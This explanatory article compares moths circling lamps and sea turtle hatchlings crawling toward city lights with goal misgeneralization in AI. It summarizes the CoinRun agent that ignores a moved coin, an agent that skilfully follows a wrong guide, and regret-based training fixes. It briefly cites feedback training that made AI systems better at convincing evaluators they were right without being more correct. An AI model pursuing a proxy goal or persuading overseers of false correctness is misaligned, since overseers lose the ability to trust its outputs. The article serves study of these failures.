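# Moths at lamps and turtle hatchlings at city lights as examples of goal misgeneralization

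## Evolved cues, trained goals and what happens when the setting changes

Insects that circle lamps and newly hatched sea turtles that crawl inland toward street lighting can serve as biological illustrations of goal misgeneralization, a problem in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend). A trained AI system shows goal misgeneralization when it stays competent in a new situation but pursues an aim that only coincided with the intended one in training. Similarly, each animal follows a sensory cue that led to safety on nights without artificial light but no longer does when artificial light is present.

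A hatchling's cue is a bright, low horizon, which on a dark beach lies over the sea. Witherington (2022) explains in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* that lighting on land produces a misleading field of light directed toward the land.

Natural selection can favor such a rule if animals with it leave more offspring than animals without it, even if the animals have no notion of survival or reproduction. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a well-measured case. *Caenorhabditis elegans foraging patterns follow a simple rule of thumb* reports how worms responded to twelve strains of bacteria at densities spanning four orders of magnitude. The worms responded mainly to the number of bacteria per unit of surface, and strain and biomass content made no difference. Separate measurements of how each food affected fitness showed that the worms' rule was close to optimal. A worm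 can therefore do well by tracking the density of bacteria, without estimating how many offspring a patch of food will support.

A more exact rule would not necessarily spread. An animal that weighed all its evidence by the laws of probability might need a large brain that uses a lot of energy, and selection favors a mechanism only if it adds more to reproduction than it takes away. *Trust your gut* draws the usual conclusion that selection can favor a simpler, less accurate rule of thumb. An animal with such a rule depends on the link between the one thing it tracks and its fitness.

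For the worm, the density of bacteria is a proxy, meaning a cue or aim that went along with what selection or a reward favored in the past but is not the same thing. Proxies fail under distributional shift, a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it now acts. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when rapid environmental change causes an animal's once-useful response to lead to a harmful choice. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) introduced the term to extend the older idea of an ecological trap, which concerns poor choices of habitat, to any decision about behavior or life history. An evolutionary trap can drive a population extinct if numbers fall too low before the animals adapt.

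Some biologists use the word more strictly. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve it for the most severe cases, in which animals prefer the option that is worst for their fitness. *Evolution of the polycrisis*, a review that extends the concept to human societies, lists insects at artificial lights among the key examples. Whether these insects meet the stricter definition depends on what keeps them there, since a reflex that holds a moth near a lamp is not obviously a preference for lamps.

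### Goal misgeneralization

The AI term grew out of work on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program, the agent, takes actions and receives a numerical reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent trained to maximize a reward R, the intended objective, and then placed in a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′, called its behavioral objective. For this to happen, training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with R during training but stop correlating with R afterward. These conditions do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy.

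The definition must separate competence at the wrong task from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent is a device, meaning a fixed mapping from observations to actions. They count low reward as goal misgeneralization when the path is more probable under the first explanation. They checked the method on paths they had constructed in a small grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a path that imitated a breakdown of skill. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers mostly judge by watching the agent's behavior.

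Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a broader definition that covers any learning system. Under it, a system's behavior is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the system as performing that task well. The system doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire it, which is one reason the definition is easier to apply to an insect. They also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform well.

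A badly specified reward is a different fault, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the system scores highly by doing something they did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them correct more often. In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be exactly what the designers intended, but the system scores poorly on it once the setting changes. The two faults can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

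A correct reward does not determine which goal a system learns, because more than one goal can earn it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which engineers train a system on labels that are always correct. The system may learn to predict correct labels, or to predict the labels that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal throughout training, and they differ only on a case that would fool the engineer.

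### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural-network agent on 100,000 program-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random accessible spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

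The raw success rate is a poor guide here because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a script that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters, and show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the percentages do not apply to the original experiment. As another check, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

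The original agent usually ignored the coin, but it may not have learned to ignore it completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often.

The researchers needed further tests to establish what the agent had learned instead, because "go right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behaviour in an ordinary level. The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic rated the position just before the wall most highly. The actor and the critic had learned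 different proxies from the same training.

In this game, goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere.

These early results come from small networks in an arcade game that researchers had altered to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say that such designed examples reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI systems at the time.

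Later work has been more systematic, though still in toy settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, nearly all unlike anything in its training. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Values from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target.

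Predicting which feature an agent will pursue is harder. Shape generally mattered more than color in Brown and Young's mazes. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Capability failure

A system in a new situation may also stop acting competently toward any aim, which is a capability failure. Shah and colleagues show both outcomes in one agent, which has to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order that changes between episodes. In training it often had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it showed a capability failure, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent.

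When researchers left the view unchanged but replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had evidence that something was wrong. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this world, while one that follows a bad guide well scores far below zero. This is the main reason alignment researchers worry more about agents that competently pursue the wrong goal than about agents that stop working. The case is also stronger evidence than CoinRun in one respect, because nobody had built the agent to exhibit the problem.

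### How rare is too rare?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the question of how few levels with a misplaced coin are enough to correct an agent. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a constant C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The paper focuses on the case where α is near 0 and β is near 1. For hatchlings, α would have been small on dark ancestral coasts, because the brightest low horizon nearly always lay over water. A heavily lit beach raises β.

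Ordinary training maximizes average return and stops at a policy that is good enough, say within ε of the best. If returns range from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can accept that policy. In deployment, its return can fall short of the best by more than βC. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible under these conditions, but does not establish whether a given network will misgeneralize.

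The proposed alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the return a policy gets on a level and the best return available there:

G(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the policy, θ the level and V the expected return on the true goal. An adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. A policy that pursues the proxy has high regret exactly where the proxy and the goal diverge, so the adversary picks more of those levels. A policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return under any mixture of the available levels, however rare the levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal were at the start.

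The experiments used a simulated mouse in three kinds of grid maze. Agents trained to maximize average return misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. These figures differ from the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun, which suggests that there is no general threshold. In the maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal at 1%. The strongest version edited levels as well as replaying them, and used an exact calculation of the best possible return. It was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000.

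That exact calculation is practical only in small mazes. Methods that had to estimate regret from experience failed when distinguishing levels became very rare. In the most complex maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom gets a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the method had little evidence of how much better the agent could have done. If there are no distinguishing levels at all, the adversary can't make them more common unless its edits create some.

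The approach also assumes that designers can train the system in the awkward situations once they turn up, and that the reward is reliable in them. Natural selection has no counterpart to the adversary, so nothing exposed hatchlings to artificially lit beaches before such beaches existed.

### Why researchers compare evolution with training

The comparison works because evolution and training both select by results and can produce aims that differ from the selection criterion. Langosco and colleagues use humans as their example. Evolution optimizes for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about maximizing the number of their descendants. The researchers explain that a hard goal in a complex environment has many proxies that are simpler to learn or give more frequent feedback. Eating, for example, gives feedback immediately, decades before any grandchildren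 arrive.

They also cite a 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. On that account, a proxy can be the best available solution while the setting stays the same, as the density of bacteria is for the worm. The analogy has been part of public discussion of AI since at least 2016, though critics dispute how closely selection among genomes resembles the adjustment of a single network.

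## Why insects circle lamps

The best-known explanation for why moths circle lamps is that they mistake the lamp for the Moon. On this account, a moth flies straight by keeping a distant light at a fixed angle to its heading, which biologists call transverse orientation or a light compass. A 2018 review, *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects*, credits the theory to Baker and Sadovy and to Sotthibandhu and Baker, who published a study of celestial orientation in the large yellow underwing moth in 1979.

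Such a compass would be useful to a moth. Grob, Farnworth and colleagues (2025) explain in *The diversity of lepidopteran spatial orientation strategies* that an insect leaving a crowded place gets away fastest by moving in a straight line, whatever the direction. Signals from its wings and legs are too error-prone to keep it straight for long, so it needs something outside its body to steer by.

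Richard Dawkins popularized the theory in *The God Delusion* (2006), as a model for how religion might arise as a by-product of something useful. Natural selection should not favor suicide, so he explained the moth's apparent suicide in a candle flame as a side effect of its steering rule. The rule might be to keep the light at 30° to the direction of flight, which a moth could do by keeping the light in view of one tube of its compound eye. People notice the moths that reach candles and overlook the many that steer successfully by the Moon. Dawkins cautioned that the compass explanation may be wrong, but his argument about by-products doesn't depend on it, since some other evolved reflex could misfire in the same way.

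### The geometry of a light compass

The theory depends on the difference between a distant light and a near one. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a flight of 1 km changes its bearing by less than 0.001°, ignoring the Moon's own movement across the sky. A moth that holds the Moon at a fixed angle therefore flies straight. When the light is a lamp 10 m away, flying 1 m sideways changes the lamp's bearing by about 6°, so the moth has to keep turning to hold the angle, and its path curves.

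Let r be the moth's distance from the lamp, φ the angle it has traveled around the lamp and θ the angle between its heading and the lamp. For a moth flying at speed v, the distance shrinks at a rate of v·cos θ, while the moth moves around the lamp at v·sin θ. Dividing one by the other gives dr/dφ = −r·cot θ, and the solution is a logarithmic spiral:

r = r<sub>0</sub>·exp(−φ·cot θ)

Here r<sub>0</sub> is the starting distance. At 30°, half a circuit takes the moth from 10 m away to about 4 cm. At 80°, each full circuit cuts the distance to about a third. At 90° the path is a circle, and above 90° it leads away from the lamp.

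The formula makes lasting orbits hard to explain, even though the spiral looks like a good match for a moth at a porch light. The path to the lamp is r<sub>0</sub>/cos θ long, so a moth that starts 10 m away and steers at 30° flies only 11.5 m and seems to fly almost straight in. To keep circling, it would need an angle very close to 90°. If moths chose their headings at random, few would have such an angle, and about half would spiral outward and escape.

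### Filming insects at lamps

Biologists could hardly test these predictions until they could record small insects in three dimensions in the dark. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues made such recordings for *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024), using pairs of high-speed infrared cameras at forest sites in Costa Rica. Their 477 videos have a median length of 1.7 seconds and show insects from ten orders.

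The researchers saw three unusual kinds of flight near lamps. An orbiting insect circled the lamp at a sustained speed with its body banked toward the light. A stalling insect faced away from the light and climbed steeply, slowing until it stopped making progress. An insect that flew over the top of a lamp often inverted, which means it turned upside down and dived to the ground. In the 387 videos of moths and butterflies, inversion was the most common, with 222 cases, compared with 172 stalls and 158 orbits. In 41 videos without a lamp, there were three stalls and no orbits or inversions. The researchers classified the flights by eye, which they acknowledge is somewhat subjective.

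To measure flight precisely, they glued small reflective markers to the backs of captive insects and flew the insects around a lamp in a tent 2 m across. The main sample was 538 flights by common darter and migrant hawker dragonflies, yellow underwing moths and Lorquin's atlas moths. It included eight large yellow underwings, the species that Sotthibandhu and Baker had studied. All four groups flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the lamp, and few flew straight at it.

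The markers also showed which way each insect's back was facing. Fabian and colleagues scored the sideways tilt of the back from −1 (directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly toward it). The average was between 0.79 and 0.84 in every group. For common darters, the only species with a reported score for flight in the dark, it fell to 0.17 without the light. Yellow underwings banked at a median of 48° near a lamp and about 14° under diffuse light from the ceiling.

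This tilting is the dorsal light response, a reflex by which a flying insect turns its back toward the brightest part of its view. Biologists already knew of it from tethered insects. For nearly all the time that insects have flown, the brightest part of their view has been the sky, even at night, so brightness has been a good proxy for "up."

If the reflex makes insects circle lamps, they should not circle a lamp that imitates the sky. The researchers shone a shielded ultraviolet lamp up onto a white sheet overhead, and insects flew beneath the sheet without gathering at the bulb. When the researchers lit a sheet on the ground instead, insects that flew over it flipped and crashed. Across 56 flights of each kind, the median path near a bare lamp was 3.21 times as long as the straight-line distance covered, compared with 1.21 times under the overhead sheet.

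### How the reflex traps an insect

An insect's wings push it mainly in the direction its back is facing, so it usually steers by tilting. A reflex tilts its back toward the brightest part of its surroundings. Without artificial light, that is the sky, so the reflex keeps the insect's back up and the push from its wings opposes gravity. A nearby lamp is brighter than the sky, so if the lamp is to the left, the insect rolls left to tilt its back toward it. Part of the push now acts leftward, and the path bends around the lamp. As the insect moves, the direction of the lamp changes and the reflex tilts the body to match, so the path keeps bending.

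In the example flights that Fabian and colleagues simulated, the wings accelerate the insect at 15 m/s² in the direction of its back. At a bank of 48°, the upward component is about 10 m/s², just enough to cancel gravity, and the component toward the lamp is about 11 m/s². If the insect flies at 2 m/s, this bends its path into a circle with a radius of about 36 cm. The insect can keep circling at the same height without any tendency to approach the lamp.

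The other two kinds of flight follow from different starting positions. When the lamp is behind an insect, turning its back to the light tilts its body upward, so it climbs and stalls. When the lamp is below, the same reflex rolls or pitches the insect upside down, and its wings drive it toward the ground. Once the lamp is overhead, the insect rights itself. It may then climb past the lamp and flip again.

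Insects cannot easily correct the mistake by sensing gravity. Fabian, quoted in Mongabay (2024), explained that acceleration during flight can mask the true direction of gravity. Small insects also have little of the passive stability that helps large dragonflies and butterflies stay upright.

The simulation tested whether the reflex alone could hold an insect near a lamp. The simulated insect made three corrections at once, each at a rate proportional to the error: it turned its back toward the lamp, turned its back toward true vertical, and lined its body up with its direction of travel. One group of settings reproduced orbiting, stalling and inversion from different starting points. Those settings made the correction toward the lamp 15 times as strong as the one toward vertical, which favors these behaviors, so the researchers also ran 300 five-second flights with randomized settings.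 Over the last three seconds, the median distance from the lamp hardly changed. Without the response to the lamp, the simulated insects moved away at a median of 1.85 m/s. The reflex is enough to trap an insect, though real insects may also respond to lamps in other ways.

Fabian and colleagues then changed the rule so that each simulated insect kept the lamp at its starting angle, as a light compass would. Some of these insects spiraled in, but unlike real insects, they did not consistently fly at right angles to the lamp.

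### Switching the lamps

The most direct test of the compass theory used two ultraviolet lamps hung outdoors in Cambridge, England. The researchers waited until an insect was orbiting one lamp, then switched that lamp off and the other on. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep the light on the same side of its body, so one that circled clockwise before the switch should circle clockwise afterward. The dorsal light response has no preferred side, so the insect rolls toward the new light from whatever position it is in.

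In 37 of 70 videos the insect orbited the second lamp, and in 25 of those 37 it reversed direction. In three other videos an insect reversed while circling a single lamp, with no switch between lamps. These reversals are hard to reconcile with a fixed compass angle, although an insect might conceivably choose a new angle after a sudden switch. The sample also included fewer moths than the usual retelling suggests. Butterflies accounted for 23 of the 37 videos and moths for only 12, nine of which showed a reversal.

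The films also count against three other old theories. If insects mistook the lamp for a gap in the foliage and were trying to escape, they should fly at the light, but they circle it. Heat cannot be the attraction, because LEDs give off very little infrared and still trap insects. If the light dazzled the insects, their orbits would probably not be so regular.

### Gaps in the explanation

Some insects did not respond as expected. Three oleander hawkmoths flew level over upward-facing lamps in 71 recorded flights, with a tilt score of 0.24, although lamps in the field readily trap this species. Vinegar flies, small fruit flies of the genus *Drosophila*, were also unaffected. Fabian and colleagues suggest that some insects can suppress the reflex in certain states, or that it is tuned to different wavelengths in different species. In Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light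 at Night*, Avalon Owens, an entomologist outside the study, welcomed the results and wanted to know how universal the response is.

The Moon is a harder problem. If insects turn their backs to the brightest part of the view, a low Moon or a bright gap at the edge of a forest should tip them sideways. They evidently manage to fly on such nights, and Fabian and colleagues say they do not know why. The eye may adapt locally to a bright patch. Some popular writers overlook this difficulty. Pilcher (2026), in *Moths may not actually be attracted to lights after all, say scientists*, says that insects tilt their backs toward the brightest part of the sky, and identifies that part as the Moon. The reflex that Fabian and colleagues describe instead depends on the whole sky being brighter than the ground.

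The recordings also cover very short distances, with most continuous motion-capture tracks within half a meter of the lamp. Fabian told Ravate, in *Flying insects become disorientated and trapped by artificial light*, that the team knows what happens 1 meter from a light, but not at 100 meters.

### Moths farther from the light

Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, tracked moths at a larger scale. Harmonic radar picks up a signal from a transponder attached to the insect, and the transponders in this study weighed 10.5 milligrams. According to the University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024), the team followed 95 moths for up to a kilometer from a release point at the center of a ring of six streetlights, each 85 meters away. The study's dataset (Degen, 2024) shows that the moths were male and that about half flew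 with the lamps off.

Only 4% of the moths flew to a streetlight, though the team had expected most to do so. Fabian and colleagues cite a count of two out of 50 moths released 85 m from a light, and infer that lamps may mainly trap insects already passing close by. That count almost certainly comes from an earlier report of the same experiment, so the two figures are not independent.

Other evidence suggests that lamps draw in only a minority of the moths around them. *Macrolepidoptera biodiversity in Wooster, Ohio from 2001 through 2009* summarizes recapture experiments in which light traps recovered fewer than half of the moths released within 5 m and fewer than 20% of those released at 25 m. But published estimates of a lamp's attraction radius range from 3 m to 800 m, partly because methods, species and moonlight differ.

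Streetlights still affected the moths that did not reach them. Hawkmoths and lappet moths flew more winding paths when the lamps were on. The lights also acted as a barrier to lappet moths, but only when the Moon was not available as a cue. Degen and colleagues cannot yet explain why the Moon made a difference. The result is compatible with a version of the compass theory in which lamps interfere with navigation at a distance, a possibility Fabian and colleagues accept. They add that a distant lamp can still be brighter than the night sky, so dorsal tilting might also steer insects toward lamps from far away.

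Moths may also have some genuine attraction to light. Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin (2023), in *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light*, put greater wax moths one at a time into a dark box with a lamp at one end. In 96 trials they saw no direct flight to the light, and only 26% of the moths flew. But moths walked on the lamp more often when it was brighter, which a reflex that controls posture in flight cannot explain. The moths came from pet stores, so wild ones might behave differently. Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024), in *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, tested 428 wild-caught moths of 64 species and found that pulses from one kind of cool white LED increased both erratic flight and flight toward the light.

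### Moths with a real compass

Some moths do navigate by the sky. Each spring, billions of Bogong moths fly up to 1,000 km across southeast Australia to a few mountain caves they have never visited, and the survivors return in autumn. In *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night*, Dreyer, Adden and colleagues (2025) tethered migrating moths so that they could turn freely while flying in place. The researchers canceled the Earth's magnetic field and projected a moonless night sky overhead.

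In spring the moths headed roughly south, at an average bearing of 168°, and in autumn north-northwest, at 341°. When the researchers rotated the projected sky by 180°, the moths almost exactly reversed direction. When they scattered the same stars at random, the moths no longer headed in a common direction. The pattern of stars was therefore enough to set a geographical course. Outdoors, moths also kept their northward autumn heading under heavy cloud, probably by sensing the magnetic field. *Moths Are Guided by Earth's Magnetic Field in Massive Australian Migration* (Cockerill, 2026) reports further work on that sense.

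This compass differs from the one in the lamp story. Under a clear sky with a half-moon, 95 moths held nearly the same heading early in the evening and three hours later, although the Moon and stars had moved substantially. Moths that kept the Moon at a fixed angle would have changed heading as it moved. Grob and colleagues consider the Moon an unlikely guide for long migrations because its position, brightness and presence change so much from night to night. A lamp is a single bright point, so it does not reproduce a pattern of stars.

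A confused compass also would not explain the flights at close range, since an error in heading would not make an insect turn upside down. Dragonflies and butterflies that fly by day tilt and orbit in the same way as night-flying moths. Bogong moths illustrate how separate navigating and staying upright can be, because Dreyer and colleagues caught them in a light trap even though they had a working star compass and a magnetic sense.

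The dorsal light response is the best-supported explanation for why insects stay close to a lamp. It involves no preference for lamps, so if this explanation is right, the insects fit the broad meaning of "evolutionary trap" better than the strict one.

### Rival explanations since 2024

Not all researchers have adopted the new account. In a November 2025 review, Grob and colleagues still describe streetlights as trapping moths through phototaxis, or movement toward light. *Citizen science reveals temporally structured insect attraction and mitigation efficacy*, a September 2026 paper on road lighting, calls flight to light "still a riddle" whose answer may differ between species.

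*Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025) reports that migrating fall armyworm moths steered toward the darker part of the sky, both in an indoor simulation and under the real glow of distant artificial lights. Neither simple attraction to light nor the close-range reflex predicts this behavior.

In *Why are insects attracted to light?*, Gollo (2026) proposes that flying toward light is an adaptation for finding mates, because it brings insects together along gradients of pheromone, the scent that attracts them to one another. In Gollo's computer model, light-directed flight took over the population in more than 90% of runs when the simulated insects had high inertia. When Gollo removed the directional advantage, it took over in only half the runs, as expected by chance. The model therefore shows what would evolve if light helped insects find mates,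 but it doesn't test whether light does help them. It also doesn't explain why insects close to a lamp fly across the direction of the light, or why day-active dragonflies do the same.

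## How hatchling turtles find the sea and how lights mislead them

Witherington, Martin and Trindell (2014) report in *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* that artificial light mainly affects the direction in which turtle hatchlings crawl and has little effect on how soon or how vigorously they crawl. A lamp near an insect, by contrast, upsets the insect's control of its flight.

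### From the nest to the water

Hatchlings climb from their underground nest to just below the surface and wait there until the sand cools. The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior* explains that this cue brings most of them out at night. They usually start toward the sea within seconds. Delay is dangerous because raccoons, foxes and ghost crabs hunt on the beach, and a hatchling soon runs short of water and energy.

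Hatchlings do not inherit a compass direction for this crawl. *Orientation and open sea navigation in sea turtles* (Lohmann and Lohmann, 1996) cites a test in which turtles moved from the east coast of Central America to the west coast still crawled toward the sea. Seaweed, shells and bumps in the sand often hide the water from an animal so low to the ground, so hatchlings must be able to find the sea without seeing it directly. They still need their eyes, and with both covered they circle or stay where they are. The slope of the beach seems to matter little when there is light to steer by, and the leatherback hatchlings in *Influence of environmental and anthropogenic acoustic cues in sea-finding* did not head toward the sound of waves.

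A hatchling responds to light from a wide, shallow band of its surroundings. Experiments with lights in different positions suggest that the band spans about 180° horizontally. Vertically, it covers only a few degrees in green and olive ridley turtles, but in loggerheads it extends from about 10° below the horizon to 30° above it. Water reflects more moonlight and starlight than land does, so the brightest part of this band usually lies over the sea. *Seafinding revisited* (Celano, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the horizon at two nesting beaches was brighter toward the sea at every wavelength from near-ultraviolet to orange, regardless of moonlight. Other measurements have found exceptions, especially around moonrise and moonset, when the horizon can be brightest toward the Moon.

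Discover's *Why Baby Leatherback Sea Turtles Struggle to See the Ocean* calls it a popular misconception that hatchlings follow the Moon. Hatchlings emerge during all phases of the Moon, and sometimes when it is below the horizon. Following it would also take them inland whenever it was over the land. Witherington and colleagues suspect that the belief arose because people see hatchlings most easily on bright nights.

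### Brightness, height and shape

The older theory was that hatchlings find the sea by brightness alone. In *Wavelength Preferences and Brightness Cues in the Water Finding Behaviour of Sea Turtles* (1968), Mrosovsky and Shettleworth proposed that a hatchling turns until both eyes receive equal brightness, then keeps that balance as it crawls. Because its field of view is wide, keeping the balance would lead it toward the center of an open horizon. Their evidence included the odd turning movements of hatchlings whose eyes were partly covered.

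On a natural beach, the brighter horizon is usually also the lower one, because dunes and plants raise the skyline on the landward side. Salmon and colleagues separated the two cues in 1992. According to UNC's *Sea-Finding Experiment*, they tethered each hatchling to a post in the center of an arena, where it could crawl in any direction, and varied the light, the slope and the height of the surrounding silhouettes. When one side had a low, dim horizon and the other a higher, brighter one, loggerheads consistently crawled toward the low, dim side.

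In *Ocean-finding in marine turtles*, Limpus and Kamrowski (2013) watched hatchlings at natural nests, at chosen release sites and inside a wooden arena on the beach. They concluded that hatchlings head for the lowest horizon and away from tall silhouettes, and that brightness matters when more than one direction could count as the lowest. Their account also explains why hatchlings sometimes fail to find the sea on beaches without artificial light. If the lowest horizon lies inland, following this proxy leads them away from the water.

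Bright enough light can still override other cues. In experiments published in 1992, Witherington placed hatchlings between an evenly lit surface and black and white stripes that imitated the broken pattern of light and shadow around a dune. The hatchlings tended to crawl away from the stripes even when the striped side was twice as bright. When it was three times as bright, they had no consistent direction, and when it was five times as bright, most crawled toward it. These results suggest that hatchlings weigh cues by strength instead of always following the same one. They do not refute Limpus and Kamrowski, because the tests varied pattern and not the height of the horizon.

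Hatchlings seem to need only brightness to find the sea on an ordinary night, but seeing shapes can correct their course when the brightest direction is inland. Two experiments tested this with wax paper, which lets light through but blurs shapes. In 1985, Mrosovsky and Kingsmill fitted loggerheads with wax-paper goggles, and the animals still went toward the sea. Witherington put loggerheads in transparent cylinders on an east-facing beach while the Moon was setting over the land. Those with a clear view crawled seaward, while those behind wax paper crawled roughly toward the Moon.

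Hatchlings' attraction to light also depends on its color. Witherington and Bjorndal, among others, gave hatchlings a choice between a dark window and one lit by a single wavelength. Green turtles, hawksbills and olive ridleys strongly preferred light from near-ultraviolet to yellow and had little or no interest in orange and red. Loggerheads turned away from fairly bright yellow light, although Australian loggerheads did not show this aversion in later tests.

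Hatchlings prefer short wavelengths more strongly than their eyes' sensitivity alone would explain. Red light must be about 100 times as intense as blue to produce the same response in a green turtle's retina, but about 600 times as intense to attract hatchlings equally. This may be because the Sun and Moon look yellower and redder near the horizon, so a hatchling that is less attracted to those colors is less likely to follow the Sun or Moon inland. Witherington and colleagues mention this explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

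### What a lamp does

Biologists distinguish misorientation, in which hatchlings crawl steadily in the wrong direction, from disorientation, in which they wander or circle. Whole groups of misoriented hatchlings sometimes leave nearly straight tracks parallel to the water, toward a distant lamp.

A lamp off to one side tends to cause misorientation, because it dominates the band of view the hatchling steers by. Disorientation often follows when the hatchling reaches the lamp and the light is overhead. It can also begin at the edge of a shadow on a lit beach. A hatchling in the shadow crawls toward the bright sand, where it can see the lamp. If the way to the lamp leads back through the shadow, the hatchling turns around and may repeat the loop until it is exhausted.

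A lamp can mislead hatchlings this way, but a full Moon over the land usually does not. Witherington explains that the Moon stands higher than the seaward horizon and that its light also brightens the air in other directions. A lamp looks bright only because it is close. It is too weak to light up the sea and sky, so the hatchling sees one direction as overwhelmingly brighter than the others. This resembles the striped experiment at its highest setting, where brightness overrode the pattern that would otherwise have turned hatchlings away.

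Limpus and Kamrowski instead propose that glare hides the real horizon, so hatchlings crawl toward the lights as the only "horizon" left. On both accounts, moonlight should help, because it makes the lamp less dominant by brightening the sea and sky, and it reveals the outlines of the horizon and dunes.

### Counts from a lit coast

*Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) analyzes six years of surveys from a heavily built-up stretch of Florida's Gulf coast with a lot of artificial light and few natural dunes. Survey teams checked marked nests every day and read the hatchlings' tracks in the sand. They recorded a disorientation event when the tracks of at least five hatchlings from a nest strayed from the route to the sea. The study therefore counts both wandering and steady crawling in the wrong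 direction as "disorientation", and its totals do not show how common each was.

In Pinellas County, hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests between 2018 and 2023, and 377 of those nests (36%) had a disorientation event. In the affected nests, an average of 54% of the hatchlings that emerged were disoriented, with a range of 4% to 100%. About 39% of the disoriented hatchlings reached the water anyway, and 6% ended up on roads or in parking lots. The 39% figure is probably an underestimate, because tides and footprints erased some tracks. The researchers cite a statewide average of 3% for 2018, so Pinellas County is far from typical.

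Events were more common on darker nights. On average, 60% of the Moon's face was lit on nights without an event, compared with 40% on nights with one. The share of hatchlings that went astray also rose as moonlight decreased, though the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.27). The researchers calculated the phase of the Moon from the date, which does not account for clouds or hours when the Moon was below the horizon. They also had no measurements of artificial light at individual nests. But the pattern agrees with older records. Most of the 201 cases reported on Florida beaches in 1992 happened on or near the new Moon.

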